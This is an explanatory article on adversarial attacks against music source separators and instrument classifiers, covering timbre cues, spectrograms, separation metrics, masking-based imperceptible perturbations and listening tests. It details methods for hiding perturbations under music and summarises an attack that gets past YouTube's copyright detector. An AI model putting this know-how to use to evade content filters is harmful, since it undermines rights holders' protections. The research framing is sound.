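# Adversarial Robustness of Music Source Separation and Instrument Recognition

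## How models recognise and separate instruments

Musical instrument recognition is the task of naming the instrument or instruments playing in a recording from the audio alone. Music source separation is the task of splitting a finished recording back into its parts, usually vocals, drums, bass and everything else. Neural networks now do both. Those that recognise instruments are called instrument classifiers, and those that separate recordings are called source separators. A separator produces one audio track, called a stem, for each source. Karaoke makers use separators to remove the singer, producers use them to remix songs whose original multitracks are unavailable, and researchers run them before transcribing a melody or analysing chords.

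Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a source separation or instrument recognition network keeps working when someone alters a recording to make the network fail, using changes that listeners barely notice or do not think matter. Judging such a failure takes some knowledge of which cues listeners use to tell instruments apart and what the network computes from the same sound.

### A note and its timbre

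When a violinist bows the open A string, the string vibrates 440 times a second, or at 440 hertz (Hz), and also at 880, 1,320, 1,760 Hz and so on. The lowest of these frequencies is the fundamental, which normally sets the pitch. All the frequencies in the series are whole multiples of the fundamental and are called harmonics. An oboe playing the same A produces the same harmonics but distributes energy among them differently. In the notes that *Neural and behavioral investigations into timbre perception* compares, the violin and the accordion spread energy over many harmonics, while the oboe puts most of it into the first five. A clarinet favours the odd-numbered harmonics. A note's spectral envelope is a smooth curve drawn over the tops of its harmonics on a graph of energy against frequency.

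*Musical note onset detection based on a spectral sparsity measure* describes a note as a short transient followed by a steady part. During the transient, also called the onset or attack, energy spreads across a wide range of frequencies. It then settles into the narrow lines of the harmonics. The attack is close to a single impulse with some percussion, but lasts longer with a bowed string.

Timbre is what lets a listener tell apart two sounds of equal pitch, loudness and duration, such as a flute and a violin. That definition only says what timbre isn't, and psychologists have spent decades trying to fill it in. In the classic version of the experiment, McAdams, Winsberg and colleagues (1995), in *Perceptual scaling of synthesized musical timbres*, asked professional musicians, amateurs and nonmusicians to rate how different pairs of synthesised sounds were. Some of the sounds imitated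 acoustic instruments and others were hybrids halfway between two of them. The researchers then fitted a map on which distance stands for dissimilarity, a technique called multidimensional scaling. In their model the distance between sounds j and k is

d = √( Σᵣ wᵣ (xⱼᵣ − xₖᵣ)² + v (sⱼ + sₖ) )

where xⱼᵣ is the position of sound j on a shared dimension r, and wᵣ is the weight that a given group of listeners puts on that dimension. The term sⱼ stands for whatever is peculiar to sound j alone, and v is the weight the group gives to such peculiarities.

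Three shared dimensions fitted the ratings, and each corresponded to a measurable property of the sound. The first was the logarithm of the attack time, which is how long the sound takes to rise. The second was the spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency, which people hear as brightness. The third was how much the spectrum changes during the note. The listeners fell into five groups that weighted these cues differently, and musical training did not clearly explain who belonged to which. The model fitted better when it also included peculiarities of individual sounds, so the three dimensions don't fully describe timbre.

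Later studies agree best on attack time and centroid, while the evidence for the third cue is less consistent. *Music in Our Ears*, which repeated the rating experiment at three different pitches, again found that the first dimension followed the logarithm of attack time. The attack also matters for naming an instrument. *Onset-Duration Matching of Acoustic Stimuli Revisited* recounts two experiments that show this. In one, changing roughly the first 50 milliseconds of a trumpet note made it sound like a violin. In the other, listeners often failed to recognise instrument sounds played backwards, even though reversal leaves the long-term spectrum unchanged.

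In the listening test of *Acoustic Correlates of Auditory Object and Event Perception*, participants confused instruments within the same family. The paper's discussion calls telling a trombone from a French horn non-trivial, so a classifier that confuses the two is making a mistake that people might also make. However, human recognition can also be robust. Timbre is both the colour of a sound and a clue to what produced it, and *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* notes that listeners can still perceive the same source despite drastic changes in the signal.

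### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 44,100 per second for each channel, that trace changes in air pressure. Some networks work directly on this list, called the waveform. Most first compute a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency has at each moment.

Programs usually compute a spectrogram with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and finds the mixture of steady tones that would reproduce each frame. Each cell of the resulting grid holds a complex number, with a magnitude (how strong that frequency is) and a phase (where the vibration is in its cycle). The spectrogram shows only the magnitudes. The harmonics of a held note appear as stacked horizontal lines, and a drum hit appears as a vertical stripe.

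Longer frames separate neighbouring pitches better but smear note attacks more. A frame of 2,048 samples at 44,100 samples per second lasts 46 milliseconds and has frequencies spaced 21.5 Hz apart. Even a frame of this length covers nearly the whole stretch of sound that distinguishes a trumpet from a violin in the experiment above.

A mel spectrogram merges the frequencies of a spectrogram into bands of equal width on the mel scale, which follows human judgements of pitch. A common formula is mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz covers about 520 mels, while going from 10,000 to 11,000 Hz covers only about 100, so a mel spectrogram keeps finer detail at low frequencies than at high ones. It also discards the phase, which does little harm when a model only has to name the instrument, but a separator has to output sound and must get the phase from another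 source.

### Naming the instrument

*Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery* (Kallinen, Moliner and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to label the tracks that its separator produces. The classifier is built from PaSST, a network that processes a mel spectrogram in patches and was already trained on OpenMIC-2018, a collection of clips with instrument labels. The program adds the stereo channels together and resamples the result to 32,000 samples per second, so a ten-second clip becomes 320,000 numbers. PaSST turns these into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that summarises the clip, and a further step compresses the embedding to 128 numbers.

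The last layer multiplies those 128 numbers by learned weights, one set for each instrument, and adds the products to get a score z for each instrument. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. This value serves as the probability that the instrument is present. For a mixture, the network outputs every instrument whose probability is above that instrument's threshold.

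When exactly one instrument can be playing, designers usually use a different last step, the softmax, which divides e^z for each instrument by the sum of e^z over all instruments. The probabilities then add up to 1, so raising the probability of "flute" must lower that of at least one other instrument. With independent scores, "flute" can rise while "violin" stays the same.

The difficulty of the task depends mostly on what else is in the recording. The attack and envelope of an isolated note are easy to observe. In a solo recording, the room adds reverberation and each note's attack overlaps the tail of the previous note. When several instruments play at once, their harmonics also overlap. If a violin plays A at 440 Hz and a flute plays the A above it at 880 Hz, every harmonic of the flute has the same frequency as one of the violin's.

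Kallinen and colleagues measured something close to the last two cases, on 1,062 ten-second segments from 48 songs with an average of seven instruments sounding in each. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named instruments that were present) with recall (the share of present instruments that were named) and equals 1 for a perfect answer. Their classifier scored 0.86 on individual instruments when given each true stem separately, and a classifier of the same design given only the mixture scored 0.75. On 11 broad groups, such as guitars or percussion, the two scores were 0.96 and 0.89. The gap somewhat overstates the harm that mixing does, because receiving the stems one by one also reveals how many there are. The researchers also prompted MusicFlamingo, a language model for music, to list the instruments in the mixture. It scored 0.82 on the groups but only 0.33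 on individual instruments.

Results also vary a good deal between instruments. The network in *Unheard but Recognizable* (2026), which predicts whether each instrument is present in a mixture, was 99 percent accurate for drums and 81 percent for double bass. Raising the sampling rate from 44,100 to 96,000 samples per second improved overall accuracy by about four percentage points, and accuracy for classical guitar rose from 74 to 89 percent. Because the lower rate already covers frequencies up to 22,050 Hz, which is past the upper limit of human hearing, the higher rate adds only ultrasound. A classifier can therefore get better at identifying instruments by using cues that play no part in the timbre people hear.

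### Taking a mixture apart

Separation methods usually assume that the mixture is the sum of its sources: x = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. Commercial releases deviate slightly from this. Solovyev, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) note in *Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)* that mastering processes the whole mix nonlinearly, while networks mostly train on plain sums. The standard training dataset is MUSDB18, which has 150 songs with separate stems, 100 for training and 50 for testing. MUSDB18-HQ is the uncompressed version. During training, the network estimates the stems from a mixture and is corrected according to how far its estimates are from the true stems.

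A masking separator cuts a song into overlapping windows of a few seconds and computes the spectrogram of each. For the vocal stem, its network outputs a mask, which gives each spectrogram cell a weight. The weight should be close to 1 where the voice supplies nearly all the energy and close to 0 where a cymbal does. Regularities such as the even spacing of harmonics help the network decide which cells belong together. The separator multiplies the mixture's spectrogram by the mask, cell by cell, inverts the STFT to get a waveform, and joins the windows with short cross-fades. It uses other masks to extract the other stems.

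Masks with weights between 0 and 1 can't always recover a source exactly. If the voice contributes 5 to a cell and a guitar in opposite phase contributes −4, the mixture's value is 1, and no weight between 0 and 1 can turn that back into 5. The separated stem also keeps the mixture's phase, which is wrong in many cells. Newer separators therefore predict complex masks, which can scale a cell by any factor and rotate its phase.

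A network can also take the mixture's waveform and directly return the waveform of each stem, with no mask and no separate treatment of phase. Ten seconds of one channel is 441,000 samples, so the network has to shorten the sequence step by step, process the short version and then expand it again, while side connections carry the fine detail across. Solovyev and colleagues say this design reproduces note attacks better but is harder to train. They also mention Danna-Sep, a competition entry that combined spectrogram and waveform models because the former did better on harmonic sources and the latter on drums and bass.

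The best-known separators work on spectrograms, waveforms or both. Open-Unmix, released in 2019 as a readable reference implementation, estimates only magnitudes. It uses a recurrent network for each stem, which processes the spectrogram frame by frame in both directions. Demucs, released the same year by Facebook's research laboratory, works on the waveform. HT-Demucs (2022) runs a waveform branch and a spectrogram branch side by side, and a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, passes information between them.

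BS-RoFormer (2023) returned to using only the spectrogram, in complex form. It splits the frequency axis into bands, and its transformer layers alternate between processing each band across time and processing all the bands together at each moment. The network then predicts a complex mask for each band. SCNet (2024) gets similar quality using convolutions instead of a transformer. It compresses some frequency regions more than others and predicts the source's spectrum more or less directly. Other groups tend to build on BS-RoFormer. *The SJTU X-LANCE Lab System for MSR Challenge 2025* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of several BS-RoFormer models that came first in a contest for restoring the instruments of a degraded recording.

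### Decibels and separation scores

Decibels (dB) express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of two energies, in decibels, is 10 · log₁₀ of that ratio. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the factor for a ratio of two amplitudes is 20 instead of 10.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares a recording x with the perturbation δ that somebody adds to it:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

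Here the double bars stand for overall amplitude, the square root of the summed squares of all samples. Dividing the SNR by 20 and raising 10 to the result gives the ratio of the recording's amplitude to the perturbation's. An SNR of 40 dB gives 10² = 100, so the perturbation has one hundredth of the recording's amplitude and one ten-thousandth of its energy. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, with a tenth of the recording's amplitude at 20 dB and a thousandth at 60 dB. SNR alone doesn't determine whether anyone will hear the perturbation, because loud sounds can hide quieter ones near them in time or frequency. This effect is called masking, and it is unrelated to a separator's masks.

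The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) applies the same idea to the output of a separator. It compares the true stem s with the error in the estimate ŝ:

SDR = 10 · log₁₀(‖s‖² / ‖ŝ − s‖²)

At an SDR of 10 dB, the error has a tenth of the stem's energy, or a little under a third of its amplitude. A separator that returned pure silence would score 0 dB, because the error would be the whole stem. Below 0 dB, the error has more energy than the stem. In attack experiments, the attacker wants a high SNR at the input and a low SDR at the output.

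Separators have improved a great deal by this measure and are still improving. The table gives the average over the four stems on the MUSDB18-HQ test songs. *SubRoformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects all the figures except the one for Demucs, which comes from *Improving Music Source Separation with Diffusion and Consistency Refinement* (Karchkhadze, Izadi and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues' own system, SubRoFormer, splits the waveform into 128 narrow bands before it predicts complex masks.

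| Separator | Works on | Mean SDR, MUSDB18-HQ training songs only | Mean SDR with extra songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs (2019) | waveform | 6.28 dB | not given |
| HT-Demucs (2022) | waveform and spectrogram | 7.52 dB | 9.00 dB (800 songs) |
| BS-RoFormer (2023) | complex spectrogram | 10.02 dB | 11.99 dB (450 songs) |
| SCNet-large (2024) | complex spectrogram | 9.69 dB | 9.92 dB (235 songs) |
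| SubRoFormer-B (2026) | complex spectrograms of narrow bands | 10.63 dB | 11.59 dB (500 songs) |

Small differences in such tables mean little. Some rows describe one network that returns all four stems, while others describe a separate network for each stem, and research groups train on different extra songs. Even the same model has different published scores. For BS-RoFormer without extra data, Karchkhadze and colleagues list 9.80 dB and Wu and colleagues list 10.02 dB. Karchkhadze and colleagues reached 10.41 dB by adding a generative model that cleans up BS-RoFormer's output. Average scores also conceal differences between stems. When both models train on MUSDB18-HQ alone, SubRoFormer-B beats BS-RoFormer on vocals, drums and "other" but scores 1.4 dB lower on bass.

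Wu and colleagues ran one commercial product, ACE Studio's stem splitter, on the same 50 songs and measured 10.92 dB, which is within the range of the open models' scores. The comparison is loose because the product exports compressed audio and its training data is unknown outside the company, but it suggests that the public separators researchers experiment on are no weaker than some commercial products.

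SDR measures energy, which isn't what listeners judge by. *Musical Source Separation Bake-Off* (2025) compared SDR with listeners' ratings of ten-second excerpts from all 50 test songs, separated by models including Open-Unmix, HT-Demucs and SCNet. Listeners rated the excerpts online from 0 to 100, with about 30 ratings per track. For each listener, the analysis compared the ranking by rating with the ranking by SDR using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.32 for vocals, 0.27 for "other", 0.17 for drums and 0.09 for bass. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 66 pairs in 100 for vocals and 54 for bass, where chance would give 50.

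The bass figure probably looks worse than it is, because the bass stems in the study were all of similar, rather poor quality, which left little to rank. SDR did match the ratings on the coarse ordering, since listeners clearly preferred HT-Demucs and SCNet to Open-Unmix, but it was wrong on finer differences. One reason given in the study is that SDR combines interference (leakage from other instruments) with artefacts (sounds created by the processing), while artefacts affected the ratings more strongly. Listeners also did not rate stems that the experimenters made with an "ideal" mask, computed from the true sources, above those from the best networks, which suggests a limit to what simple masks can achieve.

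*Perceptual Errors in Music Source Separation* (2025) found that SDR generally follows listeners' ratings, with significant exceptions. *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (2026) reports that the match is especially poor for generative separators of singing voices, which synthesise a plausible stem instead of filtering it from the mix.

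*Beyond SDR* (Ding, 2026) measured how separation changes drum attacks. BS-RoFormer and a large version of SCNet score within 0.05 dB of each other on drums, but BS-RoFormer altered the steepness of the attacks about twice as much. Across four separators and 50 songs, a version of SDR that ignores overall volume was a fair guide to whether drum hits stayed in place (rank correlation 0.62), but a poor guide to whether they kept their shape (−0.17 with attack distortion). The study tested no listeners, but the attack is one of the main cues people use to tell instruments apart. When SDR drops after a change to the input, judging how bad the stem sounds therefore requires a listening test, or at least a second measure.

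### The vocabulary of attacks

Training a network requires a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes: for each quantity one could adjust, it gives how fast the loss would rise if that quantity went up a little. Ordinarily the quantities are the network's own parameters, and the training program moves each of them a small step downhill. The same calculation also works for the recording, because the route from waveform through spectrogram to output consists almost entirely of smooth arithmetic. For the ten-second clip in Kallinen and colleagues' classifier this gives 320,000 slopes g, one per sample, and for a small perturbation δ

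L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term may be tiny, but there are 320,000 of them, and if they all have the same sign, their sum can be large.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model fails while a listener hears no relevant change. The alteration, called a perturbation, may be faint noise or something plainly audible, such as a slight retuning or a change in tone control, as long as a listener would still recognise the instrument as, say, a violin. Because the alteration must be deliberate, a classifier that mislabels an untouched recording has made an ordinary error.

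Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the parameters, and can compute exact gradients. Anyone can do this with HT-Demucs or BS-RoFormer, because trained copies of both are free to download. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and might train a similar model to work on. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, as is normally the case with a commercial stem splitter. The attacker can upload songs and study the output, or compute a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

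Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack on an instrument classifier succeeds with any wrong label, so a violin clip could be labelled "flute" or "tuba". A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "tuba", which is harder because far fewer results qualify. A separator outputs audio, so an untargeted attack only has to spoil the stem, while a targeted attack has to make the separator return a specific piece of audio chosen by the attacker.

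## When a change to a recording counts as inaudible

An adversarial example must not change a recording in a way that matters to the listener, but researchers test this with standards that can give different results. Some limit the numerical size of the perturbation. Others require that nobody can hear it. A looser standard allows an audible change as long as listeners would still name the same instrument, as they would for a violin played through a cheap loudspeaker. A change that nobody can hear also meets this looser standard, but meeting one standard doesn't otherwise guarantee meeting another. For example, adding a faint trumpet note to an otherwise silent second is a very small perturbation, but it adds an instrument.

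Attackers often don't need to meet the strictest standard, which is that the change be indistinguishable. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or system whose attacker would have to meet it, because an attacker who can't make an indistinguishable change can usually make a noticeable one instead.

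### Limits on size

The usual numerical limits are norms, which reduce a perturbation δ with n samples to one number:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

maximum norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is the overall amplitude used in the SNR. The maximum norm limits how much any single sample can change. Both are quick to compute and easy to enforce, since a program can clip or shrink the perturbation after every step.

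Neither norm depends on what else is sounding at the same moment. Suppose a ten-second clip has nine seconds of loud chorus and one second of silence, and an attacker adds a steady hiss at a hundredth of the chorus's amplitude. The SNR of the clip is 39.5 dB. The chorus may well mask the hiss, but nothing masks it in the silent second. If the attacker moves all the hiss into that second and keeps its total energy the same, its amplitude there rises about threefold, but the L2 norm and the SNR don't change.

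Another weakness of the maximum norm is that it measures only the largest change to any sample, so one click counts the same as ten seconds of hiss with the same peak. Qin, Carlini and colleagues also observed in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that attacks under this limit spread a small perturbation evenly throughout the recording, so quiet passages get as much as loud ones.

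A change that hardly matters can also have a large norm. *Perception-Aware Attack* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adding a song to itself. The perturbation is as large as the song, so the SNR is 0 dB, but the listener just hears the song louder.

### Hiding a perturbation under the music

Even in a silent room, a tone is inaudible below a certain level. This threshold in quiet is lowest between about 3,000 and 4,000 Hz and rises steeply towards both ends of the hearing range. A loud sound raises the threshold further, an effect called masking. *Dompteur* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, lists two kinds. Frequency masking affects nearby frequencies, especially higher ones. Temporal masking affects roughly the 100 milliseconds after the loud sound and the 20 milliseconds before it. MP3 encoders use masking to decide which details to store less precisely,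 and an attacker can put a perturbation in the same places.

Qin and colleagues attacked a speech recogniser, but their way of computing a masking threshold works for any recording:

1. Compute a spectrogram from overlapping frames of 2,048 samples, with levels in decibels. Since nobody knows how loudly a listener will play the recording, shift all the levels so that the loudest component stands at 96 dB.
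2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the hearing range into 24 critical bands, and sounds in the same band interfere with each other most.
3. For a masker with level P at position b on the Bark scale, compute the level T below which it hides other sounds. At the masker's own frequency, T = P − 6.025 − 0.275b. Towards lower frequencies T falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher ones it falls by 27 − 0.37(P − 40) dB per Bark if P is above 40 dB, so louder maskers reach further up.
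4. Convert the threshold in quiet and every masker's T from decibels to energies, add them, and convert the sum back. The result is the threshold θ for each frequency in that frame.

A component of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, which lies at 8.5 Bark, hides sounds of up to about 72 dB at its own frequency. The limit falls to 59 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, and to 45 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz.

To keep the perturbation below θ, the attack program adds a penalty to its loss:

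total loss = attack loss + α · average over frequencies of max(P_δ − θ, 0)

P_δ is the perturbation's level at a given frequency, after the same shift as the recording. A frequency adds nothing to the sum if the perturbation stays under the threshold there, and adds 6 if the perturbation exceeds it by 6 dB. Qin and colleagues found this hard to minimise from the start, so they split the work into two stages. For the first 1,000 steps, they leave masking out and search for a perturbation that fools the recogniser while the limit on its maximum norm shrinks. They then remove that limit and spend 4,000 steps pushing the perturbation under the threshold. At regular checks, the weight α rises by a fifth if the attack still works and falls by a fifth if it doesn't.

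The resulting perturbation can still be audible. The penalty is an average, so it can be low while a few frequencies remain above the threshold. It also compares one frequency at a time, whereas the ear adds up noise across a critical band. A drum hit near the end of a frame raises the threshold for the whole frame, so the perturbation may be audible in the quiet moments before the hit. Overlapping frames reduce this problem but don't remove it. However, the threshold is lower than it needs to be under cymbals or distorted guitars, because Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, and noise-like sounds hide more than tones do.

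Later attacks vary this method. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) takes its threshold from the hearing model in the MPEG audio standard. Many attacks also keep a limit on the norm of the change. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) penalises the square of the excess over the threshold and also limits how much each sample may change. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs voice recordings to protect them from cloning, adds an L2 limit because Duan and colleagues found that L2 matches listeners' judgements better than other norms do. The match they found was weak, so it does little to justify the choice.

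### Measures built to match listeners

Duan and colleagues asked 35 students to compare 60 five-second music clips with altered versions and to rate the difference from 0 (imperceptible) to 5 (very noisy). Some versions had added noise, and others had extra notes on various instruments. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness had changed. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the average rating from those four numbers. They call its prediction qDev.

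In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of ten-second clips, with at least five ratings for each pair. The alterations included several kinds of noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression of the loudness range. In a second task, volunteers heard a clip and two altered versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. The researchers' measure uses MERT, a network already trained on music, which they left unchanged. A small transformer condenses MERT's output, and the distance between the results for two clips is the predicted difference.

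The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of alterations matched the listeners' ranking. The figures are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figures from Liu and colleagues are for the second task.

| Measure | Duan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 0.09 | not tested |
| L2 norm | 0.39 | not tested |
| SNR | 0.01 | 0.26 |
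| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | not tested | 0.31 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance, computed with MERT | not tested | 0.44 |
| The researchers' own measure | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The 0.96 overstates the random forest's accuracy, because it seems to come from the same 60 pairs the model was trained on. On new clips, its mean squared error rose from 0.15 to 0.41 with listeners from the first study and to 0.58 with new listeners. The latter is a typical error of about three quarters of a point. This gives some support to the warning in *MAIA* (2025), a paper on another music attack, that dependence on subjective ratings could limit how well the method generalises. The size of a change still matters. When Duan and colleagues left loudness out of their model, the error more than doubled, while leaving out any other feature did much less harm.

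The 0.65 shows how well the measure predicts which of two changes listeners will find larger, but not whether they can hear either. The second task ranks the versions of a clip only against each other, so even the best-ranked one may sound obviously altered. Liu and colleagues describe the alterations in their training set as imperceptible, but these include pitch shifts of up to five semitones, enough to turn an A into a D, and speed changes of up to 20 percent. Anyone would notice changes that large. Listeners' judgements appear to have affected training only through the choice of when to stop. The loss itself pulls each altered clip towards its original however different the two sound. The transformer also takes the type and strength of the alteration as an input, and it is unclear what it should receive when the attack is unfamiliar.

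Duan and colleagues used qDev to design an attack on YouTube's copyright detector. The perturbation consists of extra instruments playing the song's own notes, and a program searches for the mix with the lowest qDev that still gets past a stand-in detector. When each perturbation was just strong enough to get past YouTube, the two groups of listeners gave the classical clips average ratings of 0.71 and 1.61, compared with 2.59 and 2.56 for a masking-based attack. The extra instruments don't change which song a copyright detector should identify, but they do change the correct answer for an instrument classifier, which would be right to report a trumpet that the attacker had added.

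### What a listening test can prove

In an ABX test, the listener can play the original (A), the altered version (B) and a third clip (X) that is secretly one of the two. The listener then has to say which one X is. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time. By the usual convention, at least 12 correct answers out of 16 count as evidence of an audible difference, because someone guessing would do that well less than 4 percent of the time.

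Failing an ABX test is much weaker evidence of inaudibility than passing is of audibility. Leventhal, writing in the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, calculated how often such tests miss a real difference. If a listener can identify X correctly 60 percent of the time, a 16-trial test will miss the difference 83 percent of the time, a 50-trial test 66 percent and a 100-trial test 38 percent. A score of 8 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate of about 25 to 75 percent, while 500 out of 1,000 narrows the range to about 47 to 53 percent. A group average can also hide a listener who hears the change reliably. If 19 listeners guess and a twentieth is right 90 percent of the time, the group scores 52 percent.

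In the hidden-reference test, listeners also rate the clips. Under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), the listener hears a known original and two unlabelled clips, one of which is the original again. The listener grades both from 5 (imperceptible difference) down to 1 (very annoying), and the change counts as audible if the altered clip reliably gets the lower grade. The standard calls for trained expert listeners, often about 20 of them, and for music chosen to expose the fault. A finding of no difference counts only if the experimenters have shown that their test was sensitive enough, for instance by including faults that experts are known to hear. ITU (2015) also defines a related test called MUSHRA for sound of intermediate quality, where the faults are easier to hear.

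Attack papers rarely come close to this. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, and their results depended on the question. When people heard one clip alone, 23 percent reported noise in the adversarial speech and 19 percent in the clean speech, not a significant difference. When they heard both versions, they picked the clean one as more natural 66 percent of the time. If people guess whenever they hear no difference, they heard one in about a third of the pairs. Qin and colleagues call the examples "effectively imperceptible", which fits the first result better than the second. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that online studies can't settle whether a change is imperceptible, because experimenters don't control the listeners' hearing or equipment. It claims only that its own examples are plausible, a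 weaker requirement.

Comparing an altered recording with the original is the right test for audibility, but ordinary listeners seldom have the original. When Duan and colleagues played their altered songs to people who didn't know the songs, about 81 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other noticed nothing clearly wrong.

### A hiss, an equaliser and a retuned note

Suppose a flute holds the A at 880 Hz, with nearly all its energy in the fundamental, and someone adds white hiss at an SNR of 40 dB. On the scale used by Qin and colleagues, the flute's peak is 96 dB. The hiss is spread over about a thousand frequencies and reaches roughly 27 dB at each. Near the flute's pitch, this is far below the masking threshold, which is 88 dB at 880 Hz. At 10,000 Hz, the flute masks nothing and the threshold in quiet is about 11 dB, so the hiss is audible even though it is small by the usual norm.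 Listeners can still recognise the flute, and some may take the hiss for the player's breath.

For equaliser changes, by contrast, the norm is too strict. Raising everything above 2,000 Hz by 1 dB adds a perturbation only 18 dB below the music in that range, and raising it by 3 dB reduces the gap to 8 dB. A 40 dB limit would forbid both unless the recording had almost no energy in that range. The masking threshold is also a poor guide, because it treats the perturbation as a separate sound, whereas here it rises and falls with the music and merges with it. Trained listeners can hear fairly small changes of this kind that others miss, for example as a slightly brighter flute sound.

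A strong enough filter could make the flute hard to recognise, since brightness is one of the cues to timbre. To find out how strong, researchers would have to ask listeners to name the instrument in both the original and the altered clip. The original is needed because people confuse some instruments even in unaltered recordings. Duan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues asked listeners only how different or how abnormal the clips sounded.

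Both the norm and the masking threshold overstate how audible it is to retune a note from 440 to 442 Hz, a pitch that many orchestras tune to. The old and new tones drift out of phase, and after a quarter of a second they are exactly opposed. Over a long note, the difference between them has twice the energy of the note, for an SNR of −3 dB, and lies at the note's own frequency, far above any masking threshold. The shift is only 8 hundredths of a semitone. A musician comparing the two versions might hear it, but someone who hears only the retuned one would probably notice nothing, and both would name the same instrument.

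## Attacks on instrument classifiers

Random noise 40 dB below the music rarely changes an instrument classifier's prediction, but a perturbation of the same size computed from the classifier's gradients often does. The many tiny changes in the computed perturbation add up in their effect on the classifier's output, while those in random noise mostly cancel out.

### Why tiny changes add up

A very simple classifier could multiply each sample of a recording by a weight, add up the products, and answer "flute" if the total is above zero and "violin" if it is below. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second, it needs 16,000 weights. In this example, each weight is about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and the attacker changes each sample by 0.001. If the music has an average amplitude of 0.1, the SNR is 40 dB.

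The attacker raises every sample that has a positive weight and lowers every sample that has a negative one. Each product grows by 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, so the total over 16,000 samples grows by 0.16. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each sample, the perturbation has the same maximum norm, L2 norm and SNR, but most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by √16,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.0013. The aligned changes would turn a violin recording with a total of −0.1 into a "flute", while the random changes would have to move the total about 80 times more than they typically do.

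Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy generalise this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If n inputs have weights of average size m and each input moves by ε, changes aligned with the weights shift the total by ε·m·n, while random changes shift it by roughly ε·m·√n. Longer recordings therefore favour the attacker. For ten seconds of audio, aligned changes shift the total by 1.6 and random ones by about 0.004.

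Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly around any input. Later measurements don't support this very well. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and calculated exactly how the network behaved along it. The slopes on the line differed from those at the starting image by more than 250 percent on average.

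In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also found this in a speech recogniser. Moving the recording in the direction of the initial slopes reduced the attacker's loss quickly at first, but the loss soon levelled off, still far too high for the attack to succeed. The linear example still explains why a quiet perturbation can have a large effect, but to fool a real network, an attacker usually has to take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one.

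### The classifier under attack

*End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) tests attacks on 799 short clips from the sound library Freesound. Each clip has one of 12 labels: acoustic guitar, electric guitar, bass guitar, male singer, female singer, harmonica, accordion, gong, hi-hat, bass drum, glockenspiel, or marimba/xylophone. The clips last between 0.3 and 29 seconds, and most contain an isolated note or a single instrument playing alone. The lack of accompaniment makes the perturbation harder to hide and leaves little doubt about the correct label.

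The classifier resamples each clip to 16,000 samples per second and computes a mel spectrogram with 100 bands. A small convolutional network with eight layers then processes the spectrogram and ends in a softmax over the 12 labels. Prinz and Flexer trained it on 599 clips and tested it on the other 200. It labelled 83.5 percent of the test clips correctly and had the most trouble with electric guitar and with marimba and xylophone. Always answering "gong", the most common label in the test set, would have scored 12.5 percent.

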